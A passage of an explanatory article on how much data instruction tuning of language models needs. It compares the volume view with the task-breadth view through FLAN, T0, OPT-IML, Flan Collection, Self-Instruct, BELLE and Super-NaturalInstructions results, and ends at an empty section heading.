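# How much data does instruction tuning need? The pre-2023 belief in volume and its revision

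## What instruction tuning is and how its data are counted

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to respond to requests rather than just continue text. Developers collect requests, pair each with a response they would want, and train the model further on the pairs. Around 2021 and 2022, many research groups used hundreds of thousands or millions of pairs. In 2023, LIMA, a model tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs, performed well enough that many people concluded the earlier volume was unnecessary. The evidence since then is mixed.

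"How much data" is a hard question partly because it covers at least three things: the number of pairs, the number of different kinds of problem among them, and the quality of the responses. All three usually change at once when a dataset grows.

### From continuing text to answering requests

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that a person uses one by typing the beginning of a text, such as "The capital of the United States is", which the model then continues. This works well when the answer is the natural continuation. It is less reliable for a question or an order, because on the web a question is often followed by something other than its answer, such as another question.

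OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives an example of a base model failing to follow an instruction. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, produced a list of similar requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. The list is a sensible guess at how a page with that first line might continue. OpenAI attributed the failure to the training goal, which was to predict internet text rather than to do what the user wants.

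GPT-3 may have had the knowledge it needed to answer bare requests. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) notes that it did much better at reading comprehension and question answering when the prompt contained a few solved examples, and suggests that bare requests look too little like the text it was trained on. But solved examples close only part of the gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paid raters compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. They preferred InstructGPT's responses to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt 71% of the time.

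### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a base model on written examples of the desired output. Instruction tuning is SFT in which the inputs are instructions or requests. *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2023) uses the two terms interchangeably, but SFT is broader. Training a model to translate from bare sentence pairs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", is SFT but not instruction tuning. Adding "Please translate this sentence to French" before the English sentence turns the pair into an instruction-tuning example. An example is one prompt with one response, and the prompt may include material to work on as well as the instruction.

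Write P_i for the prompt of example i, and R_i for its response, which consists of |R_i| tokens r_{i,1}, r_{i,2} and so on. The usual training loss for a model with parameters θ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |R_i|}\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log p_\theta\left(r_{i,j} \mid P_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1}\right)$$

The model assigns a probability to each token in the writer's response, given the prompt and the response so far. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all response tokens. If a response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is about 1.04. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Because the average runs over tokens, a response of 500 tokens contributes a hundred times as many terms as a response of five.

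In the formula, the model conditions on the prompt, but the prompt's tokens are usually excluded from the loss, a practice known as prompt masking. Sebastian Raschka illustrates the reason with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 50. Without masking, about 95% of the loss terms would train the model to reproduce what the user wrote.

Several researchers dispute that masking is always best. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, got better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests by giving prompt tokens a small weight when the training responses were short. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) found full loss on the prompt particularly effective when there were few examples. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and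 response. The standard loss did not give the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain they report, 6.55%, is probably overstated, because it compares the standard loss with the best of 35 settings, which they picked on the same tests. If the choice of loss matters more for small datasets, a fair comparison of dataset sizes has to account for it.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and "alignment"

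SFT trains a model to imitate example responses, called demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows SFT. In RLHF, people rank several of the model's own responses to a prompt instead of writing one. Developers use the rankings to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which response a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

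InstructGPT went through both stages, with about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the comparisons. Raters ranked four to nine responses to each comparison prompt, which gives six pairs for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. Counting pairs instead of prompts therefore makes the same feedback look about ten times larger, and neither figure is comparable with a count of demonstrations.

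Papers in this field tend to call all of this "alignment", but its meaning varies. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) uses "alignment tuning" for SFT and RLHF together. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts on its user's intentions, which in practice meant being helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledge that they trained mostly towards the preferences of their raters and of OpenAI's researchers.

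In AI safety, "alignment" also names a larger problem: whether AI systems, including ones much more capable than their makers, will reliably do what people intend, even where nobody can check. The two senses are related. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on why following intentions matters more as systems gain power and responsibility. But a model can learn the manner of a helpful assistant without solving the larger problem, and OpenAI described the InstructGPT models as "far from fully aligned or fully safe". When a paper on instruction tuning reports that a small dataset is enough for alignment, the word nearly always refers to the assistant's manner.

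### Five ways to count

The size of a dataset is usually given as its number of examples, but those examples can include a good deal of repetition. Early in the InstructGPT project, raters wrote instructions, each with several solved cases, and the team made multiple training examples from each instruction by sampling different sets of its cases. The 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set therefore contain fewer than 12,725 distinct instructions.

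A task is a kind of problem, such as summarising or translating, but researchers differ in how narrowly they define one. FLAN, the instruction-tuned model that Wei and colleagues built at Google, drew on 62 datasets in 12 clusters, which could be counted as 62 tasks or as 12. Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection, contains 5 million examples, which Zhang and colleagues divide into 1,616 tasks of 76 types. The blog post *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* describes the same collection as having 76 tasks. A study of whether more tasks help would produce very different curves depending on which of those two counts it used.

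Templates can also multiply the number of examples. A template is a fixed wording that turns an item of an existing dataset into an instruction. For example, a film review labelled "positive" becomes "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", followed by the review, with "positive" as the response. FLAN used ten templates for each dataset and picked one at random for each item. Applying all ten to every item instead would turn 1,000 reviews into 10,000 examples without adding any new reviews or labels.

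A token count measures how much text the loss is computed on. In the InstructGPT demonstrations, prompts written by contractors averaged 437 tokens and the responses to them only 38. Multiplying average response lengths by the number of examples gives roughly 620,000 response tokens for the whole set, including the examples with customers' prompts and those kept for validation. That is about a tenth of the set's text. Two hundred worked solutions of 3,000 tokens each, an ordinary length for models trained to reason step by step, would contain about as many response tokens, although the InstructGPT set has about seventy times as many examples.

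The amount of training also depends on the number of epochs, or passes over the data. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, so their 12,725 examples amounted to about 204,000 presentations. Judged by its loss on validation examples, the usual test, the model was overfitting after one epoch, but further epochs still raised its ratings from people.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared training on more examples with training for more epochs. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter base model for 128 epochs on 400 worked solutions, and another for one epoch on 51,200. Both runs made 51,200 updates to the model. The copy trained on 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on tests of mathematics and science, even though the learning rate had been tuned on the single-epoch run, which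 if anything favoured the larger dataset. The result shows that a comparison of dataset sizes means little without knowing how often the model saw each example. It does not show that 400 examples are better than 51,200 when the model can be trained for many epochs on either set.

### How mixing changes the count

Large instruction datasets are mostly mixtures of smaller ones, and the sizes of the parts can differ a thousandfold. If the training program draws examples at random from the pooled data, the biggest part crowds out the rest. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, dealt with this through a scheme called examples-proportional mixing with an artificial limit K on dataset size. If dataset d has e_d examples, the probability of drawing from it is

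$$w_d = \frac{\min(e_d, K)}{\sum_j \min(e_j, K)}$$

where the sum runs over all the datasets. Up to K examples, a larger dataset gets a larger share. Beyond K, extra examples add nothing to its share, although the program can still draw them.

A training run might draw 65,000 examples in all from three datasets of 500, 5,000 and 500,000 examples. With K = 3,000, the datasets' weights are 500, 3,000 and 3,000, which total 6,500.

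| Examples in dataset | Share without a cap | Share with K = 3,000 | Draws with the cap | Average passes with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 7.7% | 5,000 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 46.2% | 30,000 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 98.9% | 46.2% | 30,000 | 0.06 |

This mixture would probably be announced as having half a million examples, but the model was trained on at most 35,500 different ones, or 7% of that. Training used each example in the smallest dataset about ten times and left out at least 94% of the largest dataset. Without the cap, the model would have been trained on more distinct examples, but almost all of them would have come from the largest dataset.

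The cap K varies widely between mixtures. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues cut every dataset to at most 30,000 examples and then used K = 3,000. *ExT5* (2021) used K = 300,000 for a mixture of 107 tasks and 18 million examples.

The choice affects results even when the data stay the same. In the T5 experiments, every mixture trained for the same number of steps. The score on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, rose from 80.5 with the cap K at about 66,000 to 81.7 at about 262,000, then fell to 79.8 at about 2.1 million. Equal shares for all datasets gave 76.1. Translation from English to French, which had a huge dataset, kept improving as K rose. The model had only 220 million parameters and its mixture included unlabelled text, so the best values of K may not carry over to instruction tuning, but results there probably still depend on K.

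Sometimes a model trains on only part of a collection because training stops early. To compare InstructGPT with public datasets, Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on T0, a templated collection of 96 million examples. They sampled about a million, and the version their raters evaluated had trained on 896,000, less than 1% of the collection.

### Two kinds of test

Whether an amount of data is enough also depends on the test. A benchmark evaluation scores a model against known correct answers. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. In a preference evaluation, people or another model choose the better of two responses. AlpacaEval uses a judging model to compare responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons that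 the evaluated model wins.

Training can improve a model's human ratings while lowering its benchmark scores. Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the training greatly reduced this loss but did not always remove it. The test prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT models, which could have biased the preference result, so the team repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The outcome hardly changed.

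The disagreement comes partly from the different tasks that each kind of test samples. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in benchmarks, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Most of these open-ended tasks have no answer key, so somebody has to judge the responses, and two of OpenAI's trained raters agreed about 73% of the time.

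## The case for more examples

The volume view is the belief that adding examples is the main way to make instruction tuning work better. Its best support came from outside instruction tuning. For twenty years, researchers who trained models on labelled data had seen errors fall as the data grew, often along a smooth, predictable curve. By 2021, instruction data also cost almost nothing, which gave researchers a practical reason to use a lot of it.

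### The record of supervised learning

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained simple programs to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any edited text shows which word is right in its context, so nobody had to label examples by hand, and the researchers could use a billion words of training text instead of the million that were usual at the time. The programs were still improving at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it split its effort between inventing algorithms and collecting data.

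In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun and colleagues (2017) found much the same for images. Scores on several vision tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images, up to 300 million, even though many of the labels were wrong.

Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, fitted curves to translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field the test error ε fell as a power of the number of training examples m:

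$$\varepsilon(m) \approx \alpha\, m^{-\beta}$$

Here α is a constant and β sets how fast the error falls. Measured values of β ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. At 0.35, doubling the data cuts the error by about 22%, and halving the error takes about seven times as much data. At 0.07, doubling the data cuts the error by only 5%, and halving it takes about 20,000 times as much. The curves eventually flatten, but over a wide range more data reliably reduced the error, and a developer could estimate the reduction in advance.

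All of these experiments tested a model on the same kind of problem it had trained on, or a similar kind. Instruction tuning is meant to prepare a model for requests that its training data may not contain, so it is less obvious what m should count. *ExT5* recalls an older argument from multi-task learning that a model that has learned from enough tasks should also do well on new tasks from the same source. In that argument the unit of data is the task, and the ten-thousandth film review adds little to what a model can learn about translation. But if a dataset were a random sample of everything people ask for, nearly every new example would add a new kind of request, and the old curves might still apply. The case for volume is therefore stronger for varied, open-ended data than for the templated collections that the field started with.

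### Why instruction data came in millions

Wei and colleagues noted that creating an instruction dataset with many tasks from scratch would take a lot of resources, so for FLAN they reused datasets that other researchers had already labelled. They still had to write the templates, ten for each of 62 datasets, or about 620 short texts. A program could then apply a template to 30 examples or to 30,000 with practically the same effort.

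At about the same time, a large group of volunteers built a model called T0 using prompts from P3, the Public Pool of Prompts. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) report in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Contributors were asked for little more than grammatical prompts that a fluent English speaker could understand, and were encouraged to vary their style. The resulting collection had at least 12 million examples, while OpenAI's set of demonstrations for InstructGPT, for which people wrote the responses, had about 13,000.

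A team that worked this way could end up with millions of examples without deciding that it needed them. The factors it varied in its experiments and the ones it credited for the results are better evidence of whether it believed in volume than the size of its dataset.

### FLAN, step by step

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis. Up to three of the ten templates for each dataset reversed its task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. For classification tasks, the prompt also listed the permitted answers. Each dataset was limited to 30,000 examples, and the cap K of 3,000 gave every dataset with at least 3,000 examples the same share of the training. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each,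 about 246 million tokens in total.

These settings limited how much difference more data could make. The limit of 30,000 examples per dataset allows at most 1.86 million in total. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) lists FLAN's data at 4.4 million, which probably counts some items under more than one template. If an example averaged 200 tokens, the run could show the model about 1.2 million examples, counting repeats, or roughly 20,000 per dataset. That is nearly seven passes over a dataset of 3,000 examples but less than one over a dataset of 30,000. On that estimate, raising the limit to 300,000 would have changed very little, because the model would never have reached most of the extra examples.

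The team tested FLAN on kinds of task it had not trained on. To measure translation, for example, they trained a model on only the other task clusters, then gave it translation requests with no solved examples in the prompt (a zero-shot test). In this setting, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that had done best on separate development data for each dataset.

Wei and colleagues then tested which parts of the recipe mattered. In the best-known of these experiments, they held out three clusters: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning. They trained on one to seven of the other clusters, starting with the one that had the most datasets. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis and was still rising at seven.

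This curve is the closest thing in the FLAN work to the older curves from supervised learning, but its horizontal axis shows the number of clusters. The number of datasets and the number of distinct examples rose along with it, so the curve can't be used to separate their effects. The team trained every model for 30,000 steps, so adding a cluster made the training more varied but not longer, and the amount of training is unlikely to explain the curve.

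A second experiment kept the seven clusters and changed the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to four, which also increased the number of distinct examples, improved the held-out average by almost 10%. The experiment also varied the number of templates per dataset. Using ten instead of one made almost no difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four. Wei and colleagues had expected the extra templates to keep the model from overfitting to a particular wording, and called the result striking.

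The largest effect came from the instructions. When the team removed them and trained on bare inputs and outputs, the average over four held-out clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Putting the task and dataset name before each input raised it only to about 47. With the same number of examples, instructions added about 18 points, more than any gain the team got from adding data.

The effect of tuning also depended on model size. Among five models with 422 million to 137 billion parameters, tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the two largest but reduced it for the other three, which had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, in which case extra data could harm a small model.

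The FLAN team used a large set of examples, but its claim was about variety. According to the abstract, FLAN's success depended on the number of datasets, the size of the model and the instructions. No FLAN experiment kept the datasets fixed and changed only the number of examples in each.

### T0 and the value of more wordings

T0 had 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth of FLAN's size, and did about as well. Sanh and colleagues report that it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Longpre and colleagues list its training data, P3, at 12 million examples, while Ouyang's team at OpenAI counted 96 million, probably because they treated templates and size limits differently. To keep huge datasets with many templates from dominating the mixture, the T0 team treated any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as if it had 500,000 divided by its number of templates.

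In its own experiments, the team varied templates and datasets. With one template per dataset, scores on held-out tasks were already well above those of the untuned model. Using an average of 5.7 templates raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets, and adding templates that reversed the task raised it on 9 of 11. All these runs had the same number of training steps. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55 raised the median on all five held-out datasets each time. However, the added datasets were not chosen at random. The first batch had been used by OpenAI to evaluate GPT-3, and the second came from SuperGLUE, a set of difficult English comprehension tests.

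T0's results therefore differ from FLAN's on two points. Extra templates helped T0 but not FLAN, and tuning helped a 3-billion-parameter T0 although it had hurt an 8-billion-parameter FLAN. Sanh and colleagues suggest an explanation for each difference but tested neither. Their volunteers' templates varied more in length and style than FLAN's, which may be why more of them helped. They also started from T5, which Google had pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, and they argue that this prepares a model better than plain next-token prediction does. The first explanation is more relevant to the volume view, because it implies that how useful it is to multiply examples by template depends on how much the templates differ.

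Sanh and colleagues stressed diverse prompts and more datasets in their conclusion. They did not vary the number of examples per dataset or claim that it mattered.

### Scaling to thousands of tasks

*ExT5* comes closest to an argument for quantity itself, although the quantity is again the number of tasks. It describes a model that Google trained on unlabelled text and 107 labelled tasks, with 18 million examples. This was part of pretraining, and the tasks had no written instructions, so the method is related to instruction tuning but is not an example of it.

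ExT5 first tried to select the most helpful tasks for pretraining. It trained models on pairs of task families and found that mixing families often hurt performance. In 21 of 56 combinations, the model did worse on a family than a model trained on that family alone with the same data budget. ExT5 then pretrained a model on the 48 tasks in the most helpful families. After further training on SuperGLUE, this model scored 76.4, compared with 76.1 for a model pretrained without labelled tasks. Models pretrained on random selections of 55 tasks averaged 77.0, and the model pretrained on all 107 tasks scored 79.9.

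This is a real argument for large collections. Choosing the right data takes work and can fail, and a developer who includes everything doesn't need to know in advance what will help. SuperGLUE's own datasets were part of the full mixture, so a larger selection was more likely to contain them, but that probably matters less than it seems because every model was trained on SuperGLUE before the test. In another experiment, the team took SuperGLUE out of the mixture, and the model still needed much less pretraining than T5. The gain from more tasks was clear with batches of 512 examples per update and weaker with batches of 128.

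At the end of 2022, Meta's *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) went further, merging eight existing collections into one of 1,991 tasks. The team wrote that they were following "a general recommendation for scaling up the number of tasks" from earlier work. The training set had 1,545 tasks and 17.9 million examples, after the team limited each task to 100,000 examples, or 30,000 for tasks from FLAN.

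OPT-IML includes the experiment that looks most like a direct test of examples per task. Iyer and colleagues varied the cap on examples per task from 128 to a million, which is effectively no cap. Every capped model did better on average than the uncapped one, and the exact cap hardly mattered below 4,096. Zero-shot accuracy on MMLU was 42.5% with a cap of 128, 41.5% with a cap of 4,096 and 39.2% without one.

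This result shows that giving large datasets more training time because they were large had no benefit. It doesn't show that 128 examples per task are enough, because the usual kind of cap limits only a dataset's share of the training, and a run of 2 billion tokens has room for thousands of different examples from each of 1,545 tasks. Iyer and colleagues also point out that changing the cap changes the balance between the eight source collections.

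The balance between sources mattered a good deal. If each source's share had been proportional to its size, 71% of the training examples would have come from Super-NaturalInstructions and 5% from FLAN. Raising FLAN's share to 25% in one of the new mixtures increased the zero-shot score on held-out FLAN tasks from 79.2 to 91.2, with the same number of training steps. In a related experiment, the team got the largest overall gain by giving 1% of the mixture to datasets whose answers include written-out reasoning. With larger shares, the benefit on several kinds of task began to shrink.

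Adding tasks helped, as the recommendation predicted. The team trained on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, and scores improved most on tasks the model had not seen but didn't change on tasks that were in the training set throughout. Adding whole categories of task, from 4 up to 93, had more mixed results. Zero-shot scores improved, but scores with five solved examples in the prompt tended to fall. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so the model was doing well even with the fewest categories.

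### The Flan Collection: size against method

Google's second Flan mixture, from 2022, had 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on random selections ranging from 8 tasks to the full set. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. Sun and colleagues had found the same pattern with the number of training images. On tasks included in every selection, performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less for larger models.

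Longpre and colleagues interpret the curve cautiously because it rests on the assumption that all tasks count equally. In their experience, tasks don't count equally, and a model can stop improving after training on too many from a single source. They warn against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to diversity and quality.

They also tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different collections, and on the new collection with one part of the method removed at a time. Readers can therefore compare the effect of a larger collection with the effect of a better method.

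| Training data | Examples in collection | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, solved examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022, full method | 15 million | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Flan 2022 without written-out reasoning | slightly fewer | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Flan 2022 without balancing of sources | 15 million | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Flan 2022 without turned-around tasks | fewer | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| P3 | 12 million | 46.1 | 34.1 |
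| Super-NaturalInstructions | 5 million | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| FLAN (2021) | 4.4 million | 41.4 | 34.8 |

The largest collection did best, as the volume view predicts. But most of its zero-shot lead over the original FLAN disappears without the turned-around tasks, such as writing the question from the answer. Those tasks reuse items already in the collection, so they add variety but no new source material. Super-NaturalInstructions is also slightly larger than FLAN by this count and did worse. In their one comparison across model sizes, Longpre and colleagues report that OPT-IML scored 49.1 on the zero-shot test, just below their small T5, despite having 58 times as many parameters and, by their count, 18 million examples.

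"The Flan Collection" attributes its results to a larger and more diverse set of tasks and to better training methods, and calls task balancing and enrichment "overlooked but critical". It does not claim that the number of examples was responsible.

### Machine-written instructions

Templated collections are limited to tasks for which researchers had already made datasets. Applying a template to a sentiment dataset, for example, could not produce a request to write a letter from a neglected dog to its owner. Towards the end of 2022, several groups tried to overcome this limit by having language models write the instructions. This data was more promising for the volume view, since each new example could be a new kind of request.

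Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, they prompted GPT-3 to produce new instructions by showing it eight existing ones, six written by people and two it had generated in earlier rounds. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for the new instructions. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then a matching input, because otherwise its inputs tended to all have the same answer. A filter dropped any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

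Instructions in this dataset had only 1.6 examples on average, so the number of examples was almost the same as the number of tasks. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 54% were valid in every respect. Most of the faults were in the responses.

Tuning GPT-3 on its own output still raised its score on the test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much a response overlaps with a reference answer. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8, and GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 examples from T0's training data scored 37.9. GPT-3 tuned on examples from Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5, and adding the machine-written data raised that to 51.6.

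To save money, the team had cut both rival collections to 50,000 examples while keeping all their instructions. It justified this by citing its own early experiments and those of the Super-NaturalInstructions team, in which having fewer examples per task did not make a model worse at unseen tasks. So although the team's method was designed to produce data in bulk, the team assumed that adding more examples per task would not help.

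Self-Instruct also tested how the amount of its data affected results. It tuned GPT-3 on samples of different sizes and had people rate the responses to 252 new requests of the kind that users might make. Ratings improved steadily with the number of instructions but levelled off at around 16,000. On the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark, the gains stopped after a few hundred. In a second test, a stronger OpenAI model rewrote all the responses while the instructions and inputs stayed the same, and this improved the results by about 10%. Tripling the data from 16,000 instructions to the full set had brought almost no improvement, so at that point better responses helped more than additional instructions. The ratings are still good evidence for volume over part of the range, because people saw a difference between models tuned on hundreds and thousands of instructions that the benchmark did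 not show.

*Unnatural Instructions* (2022), by Honovich and colleagues, used a similar method. Prompted with three examples, a model generated a fourth, and repeating this produced about 64,000 examples. Rewording the instructions brought the total to about 240,000. T5 models tuned on this data outperformed versions of T0 on several benchmarks, although the data contained a fair number of errors and T0 had been trained on many millions of examples. This result is a stronger argument for varied, inexpensive data than for large datasets.

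Alpaca, which a Stanford group released in March 2023, made the approach popular. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the group used Self-Instruct to generate the requests and took the responses from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model. Training responses taken from another, usually stronger, model are called imitation data. The dataset has 52,000 examples, which the group said cost under $500 to produce. The group presented Alpaca as a cheap way to get a capable model and did not report how well a smaller set would have worked.

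### The BELLE study

In an early study, *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) set out to measure the effect of the number of examples. They translated Alpaca's seed tasks into Chinese, replaced those that depended on Western culture, and had ChatGPT generate more. They then tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on 200,000, 600,000, 1 million and 2 million examples, and called the resulting models BELLE. They tested the models on about 2,200 requests of 12 types, and ChatGPT scored each response between 0 and 1.

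The overall score rose at every step. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues made the case for volume more plainly than any earlier team had. They wrote that more instruction data was enough by itself to keep raising scores on open-ended generation and similar requests, while scores on mathematics and code stayed nearly flat. People usually cite the study for this contrast, but its detailed results differ from the abstract.

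| Type of request | What happened between 200,000 and 2 million examples |
|---|---|
| Extraction, classification, summarising, answering questions | Kept improving |
| Open-ended generation, such as articles and emails | Improved up to 1 million, then levelled off |
| Mathematics, code, step-by-step reasoning | Improved up to 1 million, then levelled off at a low score |
| Rewriting | Good by 600,000 |
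| Translation | Good at 200,000 |
| Brainstorming | Best at 200,000 |

The curves for generation and mathematics had much the same shape, and differed mainly in how good the responses were when the curves flattened. Performance improved steadily on tasks with fairly definite answers, the kind that the templated collections had covered. Ji and colleagues conclude that more examples would help further on these tasks, but that the potential "may be limited".

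The larger number of examples may not explain all of the improvement. Each model trained for two passes over its data, so the one with 2 million examples made about 62,500 updates and the one with 200,000 made 6,250. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, and more passes over the smaller set might have produced it too. ChatGPT also wrote the training responses and the test requests before scoring the results, so a model that had picked up more of ChatGPT's habits could have gained points for that alone. The researchers suspected a similar problem with brainstorming, where they thought ChatGPT scored too generously because there is no clear standard for a good response.

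In addition, the starting model was BLOOMZ, which its developers had already tuned on a multilingual version of P3, a family of data that Longpre and colleagues list at 81 million examples. The BELLE curves therefore show the effect of giving several hundred thousand more examples to a model that could already follow instructions.

For mathematics and code, Ji and colleagues suggested two causes. ChatGPT's worked answers in these subjects were often wrong, so more data also meant more errors to learn from, and a model of this size might be too small to reason well. They planned to try better data, better selection and larger models, as well as more examples for the tasks that were still improving. The BELLE project published larger sets, up to 3.5 million examples according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). But the smallest set in its study had 200,000 examples, and Ji and colleagues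 already considered the model's overall performance good at that size. The study therefore could not show whether 1,000 or 10,000 examples would have done nearly as well.

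## The case for more kinds of task

A year before the BELLE study, several groups had tried to find out whether the examples or the tasks made instruction tuning work. The task-breadth view is the belief that the number of different tasks or kinds of prompt matters more than the number of examples. FLAN's experiment with added task clusters gave some support to this view, but each new cluster also added examples. A proper test had to vary the number of tasks and the number of examples separately.

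### A collection of 1,616 tasks

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, April 2022) collected 1,616 tasks covering 55 languages. Its 88 contributors took tasks from existing datasets, the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, and simple puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task came with a few solved examples and a written definition, which averaged 57 words, compared with about 8 for FLAN's templates. The team limited each task to 6,500 examples, and the average task had 3,106.

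For testing, the team set aside 12 whole categories, including word analogy and natural language inference, with 119 English tasks in total. It also removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training. The team tuned T5 models on these and called the result Tk-Instruct. During both training and testing, the prompt normally gave the task's definition and two solved examples before the item to work on.

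The team scored responses with ROUGE-L. This metric finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the response and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words, the response n and the reference m, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = 100 \times \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

Suppose the reference is "The team moved the meeting to Friday". The response "The meeting is on Friday" shares three words with the reference, in the same order, and scores 50. "The team moved the meeting to Monday" shares six and scores 86, even though it gives the wrong day. For one-word answers, the score is either 0 or 100, like ordinary accuracy.

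On the 119 test tasks, the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 62.0. InstructGPT, with 16 times as many parameters, scored 52.1, and an untuned T5 scored 30.2. T0 scored 32.3 despite its millions of training examples, but Wang and colleagues suspected that T0's training prompts differed too much in style from their own, so its low score is weak evidence against the value of more examples.

A T5 model tuned directly on 1,000 examples of each test task scored 74.3, so examples of the right task still helped a lot. The task-breadth view applies to requests for which a developer has no examples, and an assistant for the general public gets many of those.

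### Sixty-four examples per task

The team then varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task in separate experiments, using a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. Scores on unseen tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tasks, all the way up to 757, but levelled off at 64 examples per task.

Wang and colleagues presented this as a break with the "conventional wisdom in supervised learning" that more examples usually help, a view for which they cited Banko and Brill, Sun's team and Hestness's team. They warned that using many examples would lengthen training and might make the model overfit to its training tasks.

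Training on 64 examples from each of 757 tasks uses 48,448 examples. At the collection's average of 3,106 examples per task, the full set would have contained about 2.35 million. By this estimate, about 2% of the data was enough to reach the plateau.

The training setup makes the plateau more convincing. Each model was trained for two passes over its data, so models with more examples per task also trained for longer. The same was true in the BELLE study, but here the extra examples and extra training together brought no measurable gain.

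The curve for tasks is harder to interpret, because adding tasks at a fixed number of examples per task also increases the total number of examples and the length of training. The plateau suggests that neither caused the improvement, at least when there were already many tasks.

More tasks also brought diminishing returns. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and, in another experiment by the same team, 54.3 with all 757. That is about 2.3 points for each doubling, so another 2.3 points would take another 757 tasks. Each task needed a definition and several rounds of review, so adding that many would have been far more work than adding examples to existing tasks.

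### How far the plateau reaches

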